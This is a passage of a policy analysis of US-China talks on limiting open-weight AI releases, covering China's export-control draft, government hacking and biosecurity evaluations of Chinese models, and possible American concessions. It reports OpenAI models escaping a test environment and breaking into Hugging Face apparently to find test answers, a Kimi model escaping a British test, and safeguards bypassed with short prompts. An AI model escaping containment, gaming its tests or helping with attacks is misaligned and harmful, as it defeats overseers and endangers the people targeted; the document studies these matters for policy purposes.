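Much of this year's evidence points to the first reason. The Manus case was about who owned the technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who justify the draft as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country, and 南风窗 calls the listed technologies "national core assets". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to competition with Washington.

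The details of the draft also fit this reading. Its criteria of size and world ranking are a better guide to a model's value than to the harm it could do. The commerce ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for an asset but not for a tool that criminals could still use. The ministry also offers easier exports to members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

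But the ministry also gave misuse as a reason. Its spokesperson said that if "non-state actors" or malicious entities obtained technology such as AI that generates malicious code, they could endanger national security and humanity. Bessent has also used the term "non-state actors" for the danger he wants the talks to address. The spokesperson added that China supports dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control. Of the official Chinese statements in this record, this one comes closest to the American concern, and a US negotiator should quote it. It does not prove China's motive, because a government may also want to keep a good hacking tool for itself.

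The automatic licence for open releases doesn't fit either reason, because published weights reach both American laboratories and criminal groups. For now, Beijing evidently values openness more than it fears either result, and the draft mainly stops companies from moving unpublished technology abroad through private deals.

If Beijing becomes stricter about releases, it may well do so to protect Chinese models as valuable assets. This motive grows stronger as the models improve, and officials can act on it without waiting for an attack or a test that proves a model dangerous. But it gives Beijing no reason to want an agreement. Suppose Moonshot trains a model better than anything in the United States. Keeping the weights from American competitors would benefit China whatever Washington did about its own open models. An agreement would only add American tests and complaints, and a promise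 that Beijing could not drop when its interests changed.

If Beijing instead fears misuse, an American promise to restrict its own open models would have some value, because holding back a Chinese model protects China much less if criminals can download an American one that is just as good at hacking. The promise would have little value at present, because the best American open models are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

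Washington should therefore find out why Beijing is restricting a model before offering anything in return. If China is protecting valuable technology, the United States may get fewer dangerous releases without conceding anything. But a rule written for that purpose could miss a small model that was very good at hacking, and Beijing could lift it as soon as the technology stopped being valuable. The final catalogue will be the next evidence of Beijing's motive. If it withdraws the automatic licence from models above a certain size or rank, Beijing is more likely to be protecting its technology. A cut-off based on hacking ability would be a better sign for an agreement, since the two governments could then negotiate over a measure that Beijing already used.

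## How Beijing weighs the cyber risk

Chinese officials have spoken about hacking with AI a good deal this year, but mostly in connection with Anthropic's Mythos.

Beijing probably sees Kimi K3.1 Pro as a Chinese success that Chinese security teams can use while they are shut out of Mythos. The model also adds little to the danger that Beijing sees in the US government, which already has access to stronger models. Washington probably sees it as a hacking tool that a ransomware gang can download and that nobody can take away.

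### Mythos seen from Beijing

In July The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials feared Washington might use Mythos against China. Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave a similar account in August, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The sources said officials also resented being denied Mythos even for ordinary use, and were drafting countermeasures, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first.

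Public statements support these accounts. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the internet regulator's magazine. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find vulnerabilities quickly and in bulk, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen named no Chinese model in his list of six risks, but he included "closed-source ecosystems", which he described as one way certain countries hold others back.

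Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, has been blunter, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, as Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?*. At a conference on 24 June he warned of "one-way transparency", in which only one side can see the other's weaknesses, according to 中华网's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026) ("China must have its own Mythos"). He then presented 360's answer, an automated tool that he said had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of them confirmed by regulators. Zhou has a product to sell, and he put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. But 360 is a major supplier to the Chinese government, and his fear matches what Reuters heard about officials.

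The fear has some basis. In May, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported that the National Security Agency, which carries out much of America's electronic spying, was testing Mythos. In June, TechCrunch reported that the agency was preparing the model for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working there. Khalid (2026) cites that report in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* and argues that Washington cannot expect China to give up abilities that the United States is using. An American negotiator should point out early that a release limit would not require this, since China could still build such models and keep them private.

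### Which attackers a limit would affect

A limit on releasing open-weight models hinders attackers who have no other way to get a strong model, but governments usually have another way. The NSA can get Mythos from Anthropic, and China's security services could ask Moonshot for unpublished weights.

| Attacker and target | Likely source of the model | Effect of a limit on open weights |
|---|---|---|
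| Criminals attacking American firms | Downloaded weights | Delays or weakens attacks |
| Criminals attacking Chinese firms | Downloaded weights | Delays or weakens attacks |
| US government attacking Chinese systems | Closed American models | Almost none |
| Chinese government attacking American systems | Unpublished Chinese models | Almost none |

Washington says it worries about non-state actors, and a limit on open-weight releases would address that directly. Beijing reportedly worries most about the US government, and a limit would leave Mythos under American control even if it also bound American companies. Washington could come closer to addressing that worry by offering Chinese defenders access to Mythos as part of a bargain. The two governments could also do so by agreeing, as Khalid proposes, on which civilian infrastructure neither will attack.

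The two governments share some concern about criminals. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a cybersecurity official at the internet regulator, told reporters that some frontier models had greatly lowered the barrier to cyberattacks (孙, 2026, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, "Five security risks in AI"). This matters most for weaker attackers, since the NSA could already carry out such attacks. The commerce ministry was more explicit in October, when it warned about non-state actors. Beijing has therefore recognised the danger that a limit would reduce, though it seems to fear the US government more.

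### The tests of Kimi K3

The US and British governments published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI (2026) describes the evaluation as preliminary, with two main parts. The first used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Testers tell the model about a flaw, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning the flaw into a working attack.

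*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking until then, scored 24.4 percent. The gap was widest at the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The US models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none.

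The second part tested models on a 32-step attack against AISI's simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 (step 11) and far behind the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

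K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks or from attacking the network. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, so the scores do not measure how much help a member of the public could have got from those models.

K3's single success matters because no AI model had completed that network before April, when Mythos did so in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed two of ten within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By the summer the best closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten, so K3 was a long way behind them.

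K3.1 Pro closed much of the remaining distance to Mythos, even though Moonshot had filtered some hacking material out of its training data. In AISI's December tests, described in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a new small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to show that the Chinese model is better, but the results support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. As before, the networks had no active defenders.

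### Two reasons to tolerate the risk

In August, before K3.1 Pro came out, Webster suggested several reasons why Beijing lets its companies publish such models. He calls them hypotheses and bases them on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

China already considers itself exposed to American sabotage and espionage. AI gives a strong attacker new methods, but Webster thinks China goes from "very vulnerable" to vulnerable in a new way. The US government would also gain little from downloading a Chinese model. On this view, Beijing has no strong security reason to stop a release if it is thinking mainly about the United States.

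Statements by Chinese experts and officials this year only partly fit this argument. Zhou's talk of one-way transparency in June suggests that he already saw China as exposed. But in September the officials Chen and Wang described the latest models as a break with the past, and Wang said they had disrupted defences built around patching known flaws. A security minister has reason to stress threats, though, and neither official called for fewer open releases. The argument's larger weakness is that it applies only to strong states. A criminal group that could not break into a Chinese hospital last year may be able to do so with K3.1 Pro, and China's long exposure to the NSA does not reduce that danger.

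Webster also argues that a model is dangerous only in the hands of someone with the skill and resources to use it. By the time Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, a team of security experts with a great deal of computing power had been working with it. A published model gives an important new ability only to an attacker who has a motive to attack China and everything else needed except a better model. Webster is unsure how many such attackers exist.

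This argument was stronger in August than it is now. AISI did not have to modify K3.1 Pro or trick it into helping, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If that figure excludes failed attempts and they cost the same, three successes in ten attempts would mean a cost of about $140 per network. A criminal could easily afford that, but would still need skill to find a victim, get the first foothold and escape arrest.

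A case from September also suggests that the necessary skill is spreading. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used its Claude models to search for vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic said two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case shows that a group can find serious flaws without a laboratory's resources. It does not show what a beginner could do with Kimi, because the students may have been very skilled and the group used a closed model.

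Real attacks have not risen as fast as test scores. In his September article, Martin noted that reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels since June but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing can reasonably cite this, though it is weaker evidence about K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public for only about a month.

### Letting the Americans go first

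Webster's third reason is that China is a fast follower. If the best Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, any new danger should appear in the United States first. Beijing would see it and could then block the next Chinese release or require a specific safeguard. Several Chinese experts have made this argument to Webster. On this view, Beijing can leave its companies alone for now without deciding that every future model will be safe.

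Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Mythos and GPT-5.5 made the big jump in hacking ability months before any Chinese open model. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company. Chinese officials noticed, and Wang cited recent cases in which large companies' models got out of test environments and attacked real systems. The United States also still leads. Two newer OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do.

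But an early warning helps only if someone acts on it in time. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In between, officials met the companies and drafted new export rules, but these gave open releases an automatic licence. Beijing may have looked at the American experience and decided that this level of hacking ability was acceptable, or it may have been too slow to judge. Either way, China did not use its position as a follower to stop the release of a model as capable as Mythos the first time it had the chance.

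A deeper problem with the argument is that American companies meet new dangers under conditions that will not apply to a Chinese open model. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected customers and could monitor how they used it. If little goes wrong, Beijing learns that the ability is tolerable when a company vets users and can cut them off, but it learns much less about what happens when anyone can use the same ability unsupervised. The world is now finding that out from K3.1 Pro for hacking at the level of Mythos 5. China is ahead of the United States on that question, and by the time the answer is clear, it will be too late to recall the model's weights.

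Some dangers may also reach Chinese companies sooner than the average lag implies. Kimi K3 escaped from a British test in the summer, for example, though a configuration mistake made this possible. Risk can also grow while the lag holds steady. AISI found in December that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held while open models became much more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed abilities to reach open models in 2027, so Beijing will probably face a harder version of the same decision within about a year.

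### Attacks on Chinese companies

Criminals who download a Chinese model can use it against Chinese targets. Chinese companies run much of the same software as American ones, including Linux. They may have had less help preparing, since Anthropic's Project Glasswing included no Chinese organisations. Chinese users can still install fixes once software makers publish them, but Glasswing's members had little reason to examine software made and used only in China.

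At the June conference, 360 announced an alliance to share its security tools with makers of Chinese chips, operating systems and business software, and with operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou said China needed its own arrangement because the United States was using Mythos and Glasswing to protect itself.

This gives Beijing a reason of its own to delay releases. If Moonshot had first given K3.1 Pro to such an alliance and published the weights six months later, Chinese defenders could have used the time to find and fix flaws in their systems. Instead, they had 12 days of hosted access before attackers could download the model. Such a delay would protect Chinese hospitals and power companies whatever the United States did with Mythos. No Chinese official appears to have made this argument in public, but an American negotiator could make it without asking Beijing to accept Washington's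 view of the threat.

### Blame for an attack abroad

If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster in another country, China's reputation could suffer. Webster compares this to the blame, both justified and unjustified, that China faced over Covid. The damage could be worst in the developing countries to which Beijing promotes open models as a gift.

However, the threat of blame may restrain Beijing less than Washington hopes, because it can be hard to tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it did not yet know which model was behind it, and the public found out because OpenAI came forward. A criminal who had altered a copy of Kimi would have no reason to come forward.

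Beijing might also reject the evidence. One risk Wang listed was that certain countries produce false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. The account of her remarks does not say which reports she meant. But if officials already suspect that foreign tests are propaganda, they will be even more suspicious of a foreign investigation after a disaster. An accusation from Washington alone would probably start a dispute over evidence before it led to any restriction.

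### Hugging Face and the defenders

The July break-in gave Beijing a good argument for openness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their tests. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

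Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. The safeguards of commercial models blocked this work because the records included attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Because the model ran on the company's own servers, the analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

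Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, concludes that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it helps or harms American security. The attack came from a closed American model, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself. Had Washington banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been left with American ones that would not do the job. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and that Chinese state hackers are a serious threat. The incident also gives Beijing a useful example in the argument over who is dangerous.

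The case is a much weaker argument against a narrow limit. GLM-5.2 sorted through the records well enough despite scoring only 24 percent on ExploitBench. If a limit applied only to models that hack about as well as K3.1 Pro or better, defenders could still download models for this kind of work. But finding unknown flaws before an attacker does takes much the same ability as attacking, so defenders would still need access to the stronger models for that, perhaps through an alliance like Zhou's.

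### What could change Beijing's view

Chinese officials could change their minds quickly. In July Schneider, of ChinaTalk, told Mallaby that Beijing had not yet had the kind of shock that Mythos gave Washington. Until April, he said, even someone reading every email in the White House would have found no sign that the Trump administration was about to start restricting American models. China moved just as abruptly from dismissing Covid to imposing lockdowns. Such sudden changes are hard to forecast. According to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), analysts also warned in July that China's policy on open weights might be about to change, but four months later Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

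A serious attack inside China would be the event most likely to change Beijing's position, particularly if criminals had used a Chinese open model to shut down hospitals, payments or a power grid. Domestic investigators would have the evidence, and officials could not easily blame Washington. Beijing might respond by stopping only the most advanced releases. Webster mentions that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expects a major incident could have that effect.

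A test could also change Beijing's view before anyone was hurt, as Mythos changed Washington's. AISI has found that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5, but that finding comes from a foreign government. It would carry more weight in Beijing if Chinese specialists repeated the test and then tried the model on copies of Chinese banking or hospital systems. This is one more reason for the two governments to begin by comparing tests of models that are already public.

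Beijing might also act if a closed American model caused a disaster in the United States and a Chinese company was about to publish a model with similar abilities. The fast-follower argument depends on this kind of warning, which would be hard to ignore. A disaster in a third country is less likely to move Beijing, because officials could dispute which model the attackers had used.

Chinese officials may show that their view is changing before they restrict anything. So far, they have named only American models as hacking threats. If Chen's ministry names Kimi or GLM alongside Mythos in its next warning, that would be a good time for Washington to propose a limit.

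## How Beijing weighs the biological risk

Both governments hack, and both want AI models that are good at it. A pandemic virus is much less useful as a weapon than hacking. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes biological weapons as slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons. A contagious disease can also soon spread back to the country that released it.

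A limit on open weights would address Beijing's fears about biological attacks better than its fears about hacking. Beijing seems to fear hacking by the US government most, and such a limit would hardly affect that government. An epidemic makes more sense as a weapon for a terrorist group or a lone fanatic who doesn't care where it spreads. The limit would affect them more because they can't get private models from a state laboratory.

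Neither government gains by arming people who would start an epidemic. A state can let criminal hackers attack a rival's companies and deny involvement, but it can't stop an epidemic from crossing its border. Goldsmith writes in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the risks of open models for biology "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all". This is most true of diseases that spread between people. Goldsmith also mentions attacks on crops and livestock, where the damage might stay within one region.

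Rivalry could still undermine this common ground. Vaccine research and weapons research use the same tools, so outsiders can learn little about a government's intentions from the tools it uses. Paxton argues that if Washington denies China access to the most powerful AI, Beijing may begin to distrust American intentions in biology too. Asking Chinese companies to remove biological knowledge from their models, while American laboratories kept it in closed ones, could add to that distrust. Limiting the request to published models and binding American ones equally would help.

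### What Chinese law and policy cover

China's Biosecurity Law, which Xi called for early in the Covid epidemic, took effect in April 2021. It covers infectious diseases, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, genetic resources, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Individuals may not buy or hold equipment and biological agents on an official control list, and organisations must register any they buy. The law is older than today's language models and controls laboratories and materials, so it gives Moonshot no guidance on what knowledge a model may contain.

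Deliberate attack is only one of the risks the law addresses. *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026), a survey of Chinese policy, discusses deliberate misuse together with other "low-probability, high-impact risks", and separately covers infectious disease, laboratory safety and threats to farming.

According to Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, the October draft of the export catalogue would also stop foreigners from acquiring Chinese platforms for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them. But the same restrictions cover cell and gene therapies, which are valuable products, so they may be meant more to protect an industry than to prevent an epidemic.

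Official documents on AI deal with biological misuse more directly. Version 2.0 of the national AI safety framework warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version did. A year later the government issued version 3.0. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. He also said that it calls for stronger safety management of open-source AI, but he talked mainly about AI agents and did not mention biology.

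Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of combining AI with biology. However, an earlier issue noted that new Chinese guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

### What Chinese experts say

Some prominent Chinese scientists share the American concern. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which deals with AI and the life sciences. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led a report that points to the possible misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, he and his colleagues wrote it for a conference that the internet regulator organises, so its officials have probably at least heard the argument.

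The commentary around the May summit was more mixed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields where AI could give non-state actors new means of attack. The think tank China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations mentioned biology only as one area where loss of control over AI could cause trouble. Cai Cuihong, who objected in advance to treating open-source models as a threat, included cyberattacks, fraud and nuclear command among the high-risk subjects she thought the two countries should discuss, but not biology.

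Biological misuse has a firmer place in policy in the United States and Britain than in China. The government institutes that test AI in both countries treat a major biological attack with AI as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Beijing includes biological misuse on official lists of risks, but no Chinese official appears to have said that it would justify holding back a model. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which may explain why.

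The two governments differ less than their testing institutes do, though. Bessent did not single out biology either in the reported version of his September list of risks, and Washington still exempts open models from its own testing framework.

### How Chinese models behave in tests

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (May 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cited an evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 less reliable than US models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons. They took this as a sign that Chinese open models are riskier than American ones.

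US government testers found something similar in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often several models complied when asked a private set of sensitive biological questions, and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would still have counted against a model.

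CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so the model's only protection was the refusals Z.ai had trained into it. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra protections their developers run on their servers. Z.ai's own hosted service might have done better, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it as CAISI did and can then remove the refusals.

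Newer Chinese models are more likely than older ones to refuse harmful requests made directly. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 percent when they tried to defeat its safeguards.

The most useful Chinese results are in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change or veto the findings. The model did better than human baselines on some biological tests, and Concordia AI concluded that it might help people who lack the knowledge with certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment has failed. The model's dangerous abilities were still below those of the best open and closed models.

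When the testers attacked the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding guardrails around the model made it 18 to 47 points more robust, with the largest gain in biology. Those guardrails do not come with downloaded weights, so publishing the weights gives up that protection. An American negotiator could make this point by citing a report that a Chinese company commissioned and a Chinese organisation wrote.

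Concordia AI has also tracked how the risk changes over time. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers an earlier round of its monitoring, reported that the highest biological risk score of any model had risen 38 percent in a year. In August, AI Safety in China reported that the scores had since risen severalfold, though some of the increase may be due to a new version of the monitoring platform that Concordia AI had just launched.

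The strongest Chinese warning came in July from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its researchers tested 14 Chinese and American models for *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) and found that determined users could get past the biological safeguards of both open and closed models. They call AI-enabled biological misuse "a profound, near-term threat to global security" and worry specifically about non-state actors. The paper is better evidence about safeguards than about real weapons. Its abstract reports laboratory confirmation of some results, but according to its introduction, the team did not carry out the physical synthesis in its main case study.

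Webster suggested in August that a biological proof of concept, ideally in a laboratory, could capture Chinese leaders' imaginations and lead to new controls. The Shanghai paper comes close to such a proof, and Chinese companies kept publishing strong models in the months after it appeared. Either the paper did not reach the leaders, or they did not think it justified withholding weights.

### Whether a novice could use the help

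Chinese officials could accept all these test results and still doubt that the danger is large. A model that answers biological questions well is clearly useful to someone who already works in a laboratory, but it is much less clear that it could guide an untrained person through work that requires practical skill and suitable equipment and materials.

Some evidence suggests that models now supply part of what beginners lack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, a skill people once learned mainly from experienced colleagues. Concordia AI's November findings on DeepSeek indicate that a Chinese open model can do some of this too. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several large developers added stronger safeguards to their models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful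 help to novices. That was a reasonable precaution, but such test results do not show that the models provide this help.

On the other side, SecureBio, a non-profit that has supplied AI companies with lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out, wrote in its *2025 in Review* that how test scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". Real cases so far also involve experts. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could have supported the development of biological weapons. All five involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Paxton notes that Claude supplied information in one of them because the research appeared to be aimed at weakening a pathogen, which shows how hard it is for a model to detect a user's intent.

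Five cases from one company can't settle the matter. Anthropic could find them because it keeps records of what its customers ask, and nobody keeps such records for a downloaded copy of Kimi. Still, the evidence that models help trained people is considerably stronger than the evidence that they can turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. This weakens the case for a limit but doesn't eliminate it, because a few trained people have bad intentions. It also gives Beijing a respectable reason to say that controls on laboratories and materials should come first.

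### The memory of Covid

A second epidemic blamed on China would hurt Beijing far more than a cyberattack blamed on a Chinese model. The two governments still dispute the origin of Covid-19. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory in Wuhan for the pandemic. That month, a Chinese government white paper suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

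The dispute over the origins of Covid could make Beijing more cautious. If Chinese institutes had tested a model before release and found that it gave no dangerous help, Beijing could show after an outbreak that it had taken care. But the dispute could also make officials defensive. They might hear an American question about what Chinese models can do in virology as the start of another accusation, and refuse to hand over test results that Washington could later use as evidence. No Chinese official appears to have publicly linked Covid to open weights, so both reactions are guesses. Negotiators can make the cautious reaction more likely by keeping the origins of Covid out of the talks and letting each country's institutes test its own models first.

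### Whether filtering would be enough for Beijing

Even if the Chinese government feared the biological risk, it might not stop companies from publishing weights. Webster points out that China's rules on generative AI already cover several stages of a model's development, from training data to the finished service. Officials could require companies to remove dangerous biology from the training data and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then decide that these measures are enough for China.

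The tests of Kimi and DeepSeek show that refusals would not be enough for an open model. Filtering the training data is more promising, because in biology it has withstood retraining far better than refusals have. It should also hurt companies' business less than filtering out hacking would, since hardly any of their customers need a chatbot that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. If Beijing chose thorough filtering on its own, Washington would get much of what it wants from a biological limit.

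Specialised AI tools that work on genes and proteins pose a biological risk too, not just general models. Researchers surveyed 375 of these tools for the international report, and only 3 percent have any safeguards, according to BISI. Among the best-performing tools, 23 percent have high potential for misuse, and most of those are fully open. Such tools are usually far smaller than Kimi, so the size limits in China's October draft would miss most of them, although the draft's separate rule on models trained with "important data" might cover some. An agreement on biological risk would need to name these tools.

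### The limit Beijing might accept soonest

The first biological limit that Beijing accepts may well be on DNA orders rather than model weights. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world, and governments can require them to check each order and the customer's identity. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is close to the foreign ministry, call for this screening to be mandatory in a joint statement published by NTI. They also name misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wants stronger screening too.

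Screening suits Beijing because it extends the approach of the Biosecurity Law and places no burden on Chinese AI companies. Unlike a release limit, it would also work against people using models that are already public. The statement binds neither government and lets each country adapt the rules to its own laws, but it is the closest that Chinese and American experts have come to a common text on this danger.

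For open weights, the easiest next step is a shared biological test that developers run before publication. The joint statement already supports assessing AI's biological risks together and developing technical safeguards, but doesn't mention withholding models. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments exchange methods for testing whether models help with biological weapons, much as Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify arms control during the Cold War. The testers would have to keep the test questions secret, since a published list would show a terrorist what to study.

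Developers could then agree to hold back any model until it passes. Beijing would find this much easier to accept than a permanent ban, because Moonshot or DeepSeek could filter the training data and try again. To keep a company from passing just by training its model to refuse, the testers should also retrain each model a little and see whether the dangerous knowledge comes back.

The two sides would still have to agree on a passing score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can already download, beats human baselines on some biological tests, so it might fail under a strict threshold. Beijing would probably resist a rule that labeled a famous Chinese model a biological danger, and Washington would lose little by applying the rule only to future models.

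## What the United States could offer in return

A release limit would at first hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, so China will want something in return. The United States could plausibly offer six things, though neither government appears to have linked any of them to open weights.

| Offer | Has Beijing asked for it? | Has Washington ruled it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Looser chip controls | Yes, since at least 2024 | Yes for the most advanced chips, but it has licensed some lesser ones |
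| Equal limits on American open models | A state-linked account has demanded equal rules for US companies | No, but its policy is to encourage open models |
| Limits on closed models like Mythos | Not publicly | Not formally, but Trump is reluctant |
| Access to Mythos for Chinese defenders | Officials have reportedly complained about being denied it | In practice, yes |
| No blacklisting of Chinese AI companies | Yes, with a threat of countermeasures | No, but it has threatened sanctions |
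| Help with testing | Not publicly | No, it has proposed an exchange |

### Looser chip controls

At the Geneva meeting in 2024, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips, according to people familiar with the talks who are cited in *MAD problem*. Little suggests that their priorities have changed. In July, Asia Times quoted Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, as saying that China truly cared about access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington would not compromise on either.

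Washington has compromised a little. It still bans sales of the most advanced chips, but it has cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's less advanced H200. Each may buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 chips in all. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that a US trade official said "very few" had been delivered by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September.

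Trump said in May that China had not approved the chip purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes this to the American terms instead. Under rules from January, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden access. Accepting those terms would also mean recognising Washington's authority over China's supply chain. But Beijing also has an industry to protect. Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to the same article.

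On either account, China turned down chips it could have had, so offering more H200 licences on the same terms would gain the United States very little. China would value better terms or better chips more, but they would also be riskier for the United States. Chinese companies could use the chips to train stronger models, including models for hacking American systems, and the United States couldn't take the chips back after delivery.

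Renting out computing power would be a safer offer. If Moonshot delayed publishing a model's weights, Washington could let it rent American chips in a data centre abroad to serve customers in the meantime. The revenue would make up for much of what the delay cost the company, and the data centre's operator could cut Moonshot off if it published early. The operator would have to watch for renters who used the chips to train new models instead.

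American policy is instead moving to restrict Chinese access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department ordered overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The department also added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. Identifying customers would make a supervised rental easier to run, but nobody in the administration appears to have proposed one.

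### Equal limits on American open models

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, wrote that Washington must prove its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion could take place, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also said the two sides should decide together what counts as a real security threat and what is only competition. The post doesn't mention American open models, but a rule that covered only Chinese ones would not meet its demand for equal rules.

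Two weeks later Bessent said he expected the talks to "cover both open and closed weight models" (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He did not mention a limit, and neither government has said whether the two teams went on to discuss open models.

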